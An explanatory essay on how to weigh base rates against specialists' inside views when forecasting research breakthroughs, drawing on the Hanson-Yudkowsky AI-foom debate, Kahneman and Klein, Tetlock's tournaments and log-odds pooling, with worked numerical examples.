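If someone proves the conjecture, that single proof can show that Ruth's list was wrong, for instance by avoiding everything on it, but it can't show how often lists like hers are right. It also wouldn't be safe to assume that being right about three-year questions makes her right about the next forty years, since FRI's tournament found almost no link between short-run accuracy and long-run views.

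A group can produce results faster than one person. If thirty mathematicians each recorded five independent items about different problems, the group would have 150 resolved predictions by the last date. Those could show whether specialists' lists of barriers are better than base rates on average. If they are, the foundation would have a reason to ask Ruth for her list, but five results each would be far too few for it to judge whether to prefer hers to Vera's.

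## How much weight should an inside view get against a base rate?

Suppose the foundation has Ruth's list of barriers and Omar's count of similar conjectures. Ruth has too few resolved predictions to show that her judgement is good, so the foundation has to decide how far her reasons should move its estimate from the base rate. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, and Eliezer Yudkowsky have argued about this kind of question for years, mostly over forecasts of AI.

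### Hanson's case for base rates

In the mailing-list post *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, Hanson (2005) asked whether people overestimate technical change because they imagine the process that will produce an innovation instead of checking how long similar innovations took. Yudkowsky replied that there was no outside view of when AI would arrive, because no past cases were similar enough. Hanson thought this standard of similarity was too strict. He argued that detailed forecasts are so often bad that even a crude comparison with other cases usually improves on them.

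One reason to give weight to a base rate is that it includes causes nobody thought to list. *Forecasting with the Inside and Outside View* gives the example of getting to work on time. You might oversleep, miss the bus or forget your keys, and it would be hard to estimate the chance of each. But if you were late on half of the past workdays, that figure covers these causes and anything else that made you late.

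Another reason is that a detailed analysis can feel conclusive when it is wrong. *Inside Outside View* recounts that Hanson, while doing a 1,500-piece jigsaw, several times felt he had carefully ruled out every place a piece could go. He was tempted to conclude that pieces were missing, but he finished the puzzle. In 2007 he suggested that overcoming bias might come down to letting an outside view overrule an inside view. He agreed that an inside view could still add information for someone who resisted relying on it too much.

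Hanson's best-known forecast of this kind uses the history of growth. The figures below come from Yudkowsky's summary of it.

| What grew | Started | Doubling time | Speed-up over the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 550 million BC | 34 million years | |
| Population of human hunters | 2 million BC | 230,000 years | 148 times |
| Farming | 4700 BC | 860 years | 267 times |
| Industrial economy | about 1730 | 15 years recently | 57 times |

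Dividing 15 years by each of these speed-ups gives a next doubling time of about 3 to 14 weeks. Hanson's own estimate was a week to a month, and in *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing* he expected the new kind of growth to begin within about seventy years.

This is a bold forecast to make from three transitions, and the first row measures brain size while later rows measure populations or economies. Hanson gave a chance of between one in four and one in two that the series would not continue roughly as before. Laplace's rule, after three transitions that fitted the pattern, would put that chance at only one in five.

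### Yudkowsky's weak inside view

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the blog posts in which the two argued about AI in late 2008. Yudkowsky accepted base rates for jobs that people have done many times before. Students who made detailed plans for their Christmas shopping expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, while students who made no such plans expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished about three days before. He agreed that in such cases people should ask when they finished last time and use that answer without further analysis.

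He also accepted detailed models where people understand all the parts, as when engineers plot the path of a moon rocket before its first launch. But he thought neither method could give reliable numbers for something new, where the underlying causes have changed. For those cases he recommended a "weak inside view", which means working out what the causes should do and drawing a loose conclusion only if the reasons overwhelmingly favour one side.

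His example was Moore's law. Human engineers produced that trend, so a graph of it shows what happens when people think at human speed. He argued that progress should speed up if minds that ran a million times faster took over the work, though he wouldn't say by how much. Armstrong and Sotala call this kind of conditional prediction a scenario.

A reader of *The Weak Inside View*, the post where Yudkowsky made this argument, objected that chip designers already needed more help from computers with each generation just to keep up the same pace. Faster designers would also face harder problems. A millionfold speed-up would probably outweigh the added difficulty, but a smaller one might not, so an argument that leaves out an opposing cause can get even the direction of an effect wrong.

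Yudkowsky also complained about how people choose a reference class. In *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*, he compared three classes for self-improving AI. One blogger had grouped it with past beliefs that a new world was coming, which had supposedly never come true. Hanson had grouped it with farming and industry. If he had to choose, Yudkowsky would have grouped it with the origin of life and the arrival of human designers, and concluded that forecasts of business as usual would look foolish. He called this kind of dispute "reference class tennis". Studies of shopping and homework show that past cases predict similar cases well, but they can't show which of these three classes to use.

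He made the same point as a joke in *The Outside View's Domain*, a dialogue from 2008. Plato argues that waking follows sleeping, so life must follow death. When the other speaker, Phaecrinon, points out differences between sleep and death, Plato accuses him of taking the inside view. Phaecrinon asks why life isn't more like a candle, which burns out and does not relight itself.

Hanson replied that he had never tried to end the discussion and had spent a lot of time on Yudkowsky's arguments. He argued that every forecast uses some features of a case and ignores others, so people should ask how well a given choice of features has worked before. He said thousands of economists had tested the ideas he used, while Yudkowsky had worked out many of his own. Hanson's rule was to test new ideas on nearby cases, where evidence is plentiful, before applying them to distant ones. Yudkowsky asked how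 anyone could have used this rule to foresee human intelligence before it existed. Hanson conceded that some observers might not have had enough evidence to predict it reasonably well.

### Testing the two positions

A forecast with no date is hard to prove wrong. If someone predicts that people will upload their minds to computers, and nobody has by 2060, the forecaster can say it hasn't happened yet. Yudkowsky answered this objection by asking whether he should pretend to know a date he didn't know. But he doesn't have to name a single year. Another reader suggested that he imagine spreading a million valuable tokens over the next hundred years and keeping only those he had placed on the year the event happened. He could express his ignorance by spreading them very widely, and his forecast could still be scored.

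Yudkowsky also couldn't think of a historical case in which a weak inside view had clashed with a simple extrapolation, so the weak inside view had no track record against the method he wanted it to replace. In 2005 Hanson proposed collecting cases in which someone predicted an event that they said was unlike anything before, and counting how often the predicted event happened. His method has a related weakness, because the collection would have to be complete, for the same reason that a collection of barrier claims would.

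Their forecasts from 2008 are a partial test. Hanson gave less than a 1% chance that a single hand-coded AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful, and he thought Yudkowsky gave more than 10%. If we take their probabilities as 1% and 10%, and this never happens, the likelihood ratio favours Hanson by only about 1.1. Both considered hand-coding and emulating a human brain on a computer feasible routes to machine intelligence, and Hanson guessed that emulation would come first, in about two to six decades. Both overlooked training language models on text, which has progressed furthest so far.

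Yudkowsky listed some results that would count against him. One was that researchers would push an AI with little ability to improve itself fairly smoothly up to average human ability. The steady doubling of METR's time horizons looks more like this than like a sudden jump, although AI models have begun to help with AI research. But he also expected that an AI able to replace people in a difficult job such as biology research would be able to learn many other jobs. The breadth of language models fits this better than it fits the large population of specialised AIs that he thought Hanson expected.

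Hanson's later forecast may fare worse. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he put AI at least a century away, and perhaps several. It is too early to score that forecast, but recent progress should make us doubt it. In 2008 he had relied partly on the opinions of older AI researchers, who thought success was many decades off. That is deference to experts, and the surveys described earlier show how unstable experts' dates for AI are.

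Perhaps the most useful remark in the dispute comes from Yudkowsky's Plato character, who says we should trust an inside view when the outside view supports doing so. Engineers' calculations deserve trust because similar calculations have usually worked. By the same test, Ruth's reasons deserve more weight if reasons like hers have predicted well before. The test also applies to reference classes. *Model Combination and Adjustment* recommends using several classes and speaking of "an outside view" instead of "the outside view", which at least makes it harder to present one's favourite class as the only one.

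### When to trust an expert's intuition

Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career studying experts' mistakes, while the psychologist Gary Klein studied experts such as firefighters who made good decisions in seconds. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they examined their differences and found that they mostly agreed. They concluded that intuition deserves trust under two conditions. The environment must be regular enough that cues an expert can notice predict what happens. The expert must have had the chance to learn those cues through long practice with prompt, clear feedback.

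An environment can be regular even when its outcomes are uncertain. Poker players, for example, can learn which hands are worth playing even though they often lose with good ones. But confidence isn't a reliable sign of sound intuition, because people can feel equally sure whether or not they have had the chance to learn. Kahneman and Klein also noted that one person may have skill at some parts of a job and none at others.

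Research contains both kinds of work. Here is a rough sorting of some common judgements.

| Judgement | Regular cues? | Prompt feedback? |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a step in a proof works | Yes | Usually within days or weeks |
| Why a program or an instrument is failing | Mostly | Minutes to days |
| Which of two training methods will score higher | Partly, since scores vary between runs | Days, if someone runs both |
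| Which grant application will produce more | Weakly | Years, and none for most rejected projects |
| When someone will prove a famous conjecture | Unknown | Decades |

A mathematician may have tried thousands of steps and learned quickly that most of them failed, so we should take Ruth seriously when she says that a certain method won't reach the general case. Her 10% chance of a proof within ten years is a different kind of judgement, and she has had almost no practice at it. The third row may help explain why the researchers who compared pairs of AI ideas did no better than chance, though that test was too small to be conclusive.

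Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein repeat a story about a doctor who often sensed that a patient was about to develop typhoid. He felt each patient's tongue but didn't wash his hands in between, so he infected them and his predictions came true. A senior scientist who calls an approach hopeless and persuades funders to drop it could be proved right in much the same way.

### Tetlock's advice and its evidence

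The psychologist Philip Tetlock recommends starting with the base rate and then adjusting it for the details of the case. In *Superforecasting* (2015), he and Dan Gardner ask how likely a particular American family is to have a pet. They advise first looking up the share of American households with a pet, because people tend to stay close to whatever number they start with. Most people start instead with what they know about the family.

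Much of the evidence comes from a forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research agency ran from 2011 to 2015. Tetlock's team, the Good Judgment Project, randomly assigned some forecasters to training that took less than an hour and included advice to look for comparable cases. Their Brier scores were about 6% to 11% better than untrained forecasters' scores, depending on the year. The training taught several techniques at once, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from using base rates. Forecasters who reported using comparable cases were more accurate, but they may have been more careful in general or had easier questions.

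The tournament's questions were mostly about politics and economics over the following months, such as whether a leader would lose office by a given date. Such questions often have many comparable past cases, and forecasters soon learn the answers. A question about next year's benchmark scores is fairly similar. A question about whether a specific barrier will be overcome within twenty years has few comparable cases and gives no quick feedback. In Tetlock's earlier research on political experts, accuracy fell toward chance for events about five years away.

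The superforecasters' mixed results in FRI's tournament suggest that skill on short-term political questions may not carry over to research. Starting from the base rate is still a sensible default, but neither tournament shows how far to adjust it in research.

### Combining two probabilities

Take the problem that has been open for 40 years, to which Davidson's formula gave about a 7% chance of a solution within ten years. Suppose Vera has studied it, and her model gives 40%. One way to combine the two is to average their log-odds. The odds are p/(1 − p), which is 0.075 for 7% and 0.667 for 40%. If w is the weight on Vera's model, then

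ln(combined odds) = (1 − w) × ln(0.075) + w × ln(0.667)

We then turn the odds back into a probability by dividing them by one plus the odds.

| Weight on the base rate | Weight on the model | Combined on the log-odds | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/5 | 1/5 | 10% | 14% |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 18% | 24% |
| 1/5 | 4/5 | 30% | 33% |

The two methods differ more when one probability is very low. If the base rate were 0.1%, a plain average with equal weights would still give 20%, while averaging the log-odds would give 2.5%. Lowering the base rate from one in fifty to one in a thousand hardly changes the plain average but greatly changes the log-odds one. That sensitivity is good if someone has evidence for the extreme number and bad if they just made it up.

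The formula has the same form as Kahneman and Tversky's correction for the publisher's sales estimate, with w in place of ρ. We can read w as a discount on Vera's evidence. To get from 7% to 40%, she must think her evidence multiplies the odds by about 9. With equal weights it multiplies them by 3, and with a weight of one-fifth it multiplies them by about 1.5.

The best justification for a weight is the forecaster's record on similar problems. Suppose Vera had given each of fifty earlier problems a 40% chance of being solved in time, the base rate was 7%, and mathematicians had solved nine of them (18%) in time. Equal weights would then have been right. If she had made only five such forecasts and one problem had been solved, the record would barely help, because exactly one solution in five is almost as likely if her 40% is right (a 26% chance) as if the true figure is 10% (a 33% chance).

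Without a record, the foundation has to rely on weaker evidence. It can give the base rate more weight if it comes from many similar cases that someone chose before knowing the answer, and Vera more weight if her argument depends on judgements for which she has had prompt feedback. But the base rate may also be unreliable, since Davidson's formula gave anything from 1% to 20% for this problem, depending on the starting assumption. With equal weights, the combined forecast would range from 7% to 29%.

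The foundation could also count the same information twice. If Vera started at 7% and adjusted for what she knew, her 40% already includes the base rate, and someone who fully trusts her evidence should say 40%. Averaging that with 7% makes sense only as a correction for her likely mistakes. Similarly, if Omar raises his base rate because many people have recently started working on the problem, and Vera's model includes the same surge, the foundation should not adjust for it again.

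Specialists' evidence can overlap too, as with Vera and her former student. But if another specialist goes from 7% to 40% on entirely separate evidence, the two sets of evidence each multiply the odds by about 9, and together they raise the chance to about 86%. Averaging the two forecasts would still give 40%, because an average doesn't count the second set of evidence as additional support.

### Forecasting a problem and choosing one

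The foundation needs the best probability it can get, but a researcher who has to choose an experiment also needs a model. Vera can't use a 7% base rate to decide what to try next. With a model, even one that is probably wrong, she can choose an experiment that would expose the mistake.

A field can also benefit when its researchers follow different models. Suppose exactly one of two approaches to a problem can work, and everyone gives the first a 60% chance of being the right one. Each of ten teams has an independent 20% chance of succeeding if it takes the right approach. If all ten choose the more likely approach, the chance that anyone solves the problem is 0.6 × (1 − 0.8¹⁰), or about 54%. If five teams take each approach, the chance is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. The teams on the less likely approach are useful because they raise the chance that someone succeeds, even though they should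 expect their own approach to fail.

AI alignment researchers have discussed how far each of them needs their own model of the problem. In *How I Formed My Own Views About AI Safety* (2022), Neel Nanda, who studies the inner workings of AI models, described feeling pressure to have a full inside view of AI risk. He came to think that people can do good work without one, and that deferring to others is often a better way to form accurate beliefs on the big questions. He still thought it valuable to form one's own views, partly because doing so helps a researcher choose what to do. Wentworth, who wrote about how open problems organise a field, has been more worried that someone without a model can copy the outward form of good research without knowing what made it work.

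Imitation is less of a problem in a mature field. A chemistry student can copy methods that have succeeded many times, and her supervisor can tell her when one won't apply. In a young field there may be few successes to copy, and people may disagree about which they are. But Nanda's point still holds for someone who joins a project led by a person with a good model, so not every team member needs one.

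A researcher can keep her own view and still learn from other people's. Michael Aird, writing on the EA Forum in 2021, defined an independent impression as what someone would believe if she set aside her peers' opinions. Her all-things-considered belief takes those opinions into account. Suppose Ruth's independent impression is that the conjecture has a 10% chance of being settled within ten years, and Vera gives it 40%. If Ruth trusts Vera's judgement as much as her own, she might average their log-odds with equal weights, which gives an all-things-considered belief of 21%.

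Ruth should use the 21% when she bets her own money. But if the foundation is collecting opinions to combine, she should give it the 10%, or both numbers with labels. Suppose she reports 21% and Vera reports 40%, and the foundation averages them in the same way. It gets 30% instead of 21%, because Vera's opinion now has three-quarters of the weight. If both women report 21%, the average is right, but the foundation doesn't learn that the two specialists have different views of the problem.
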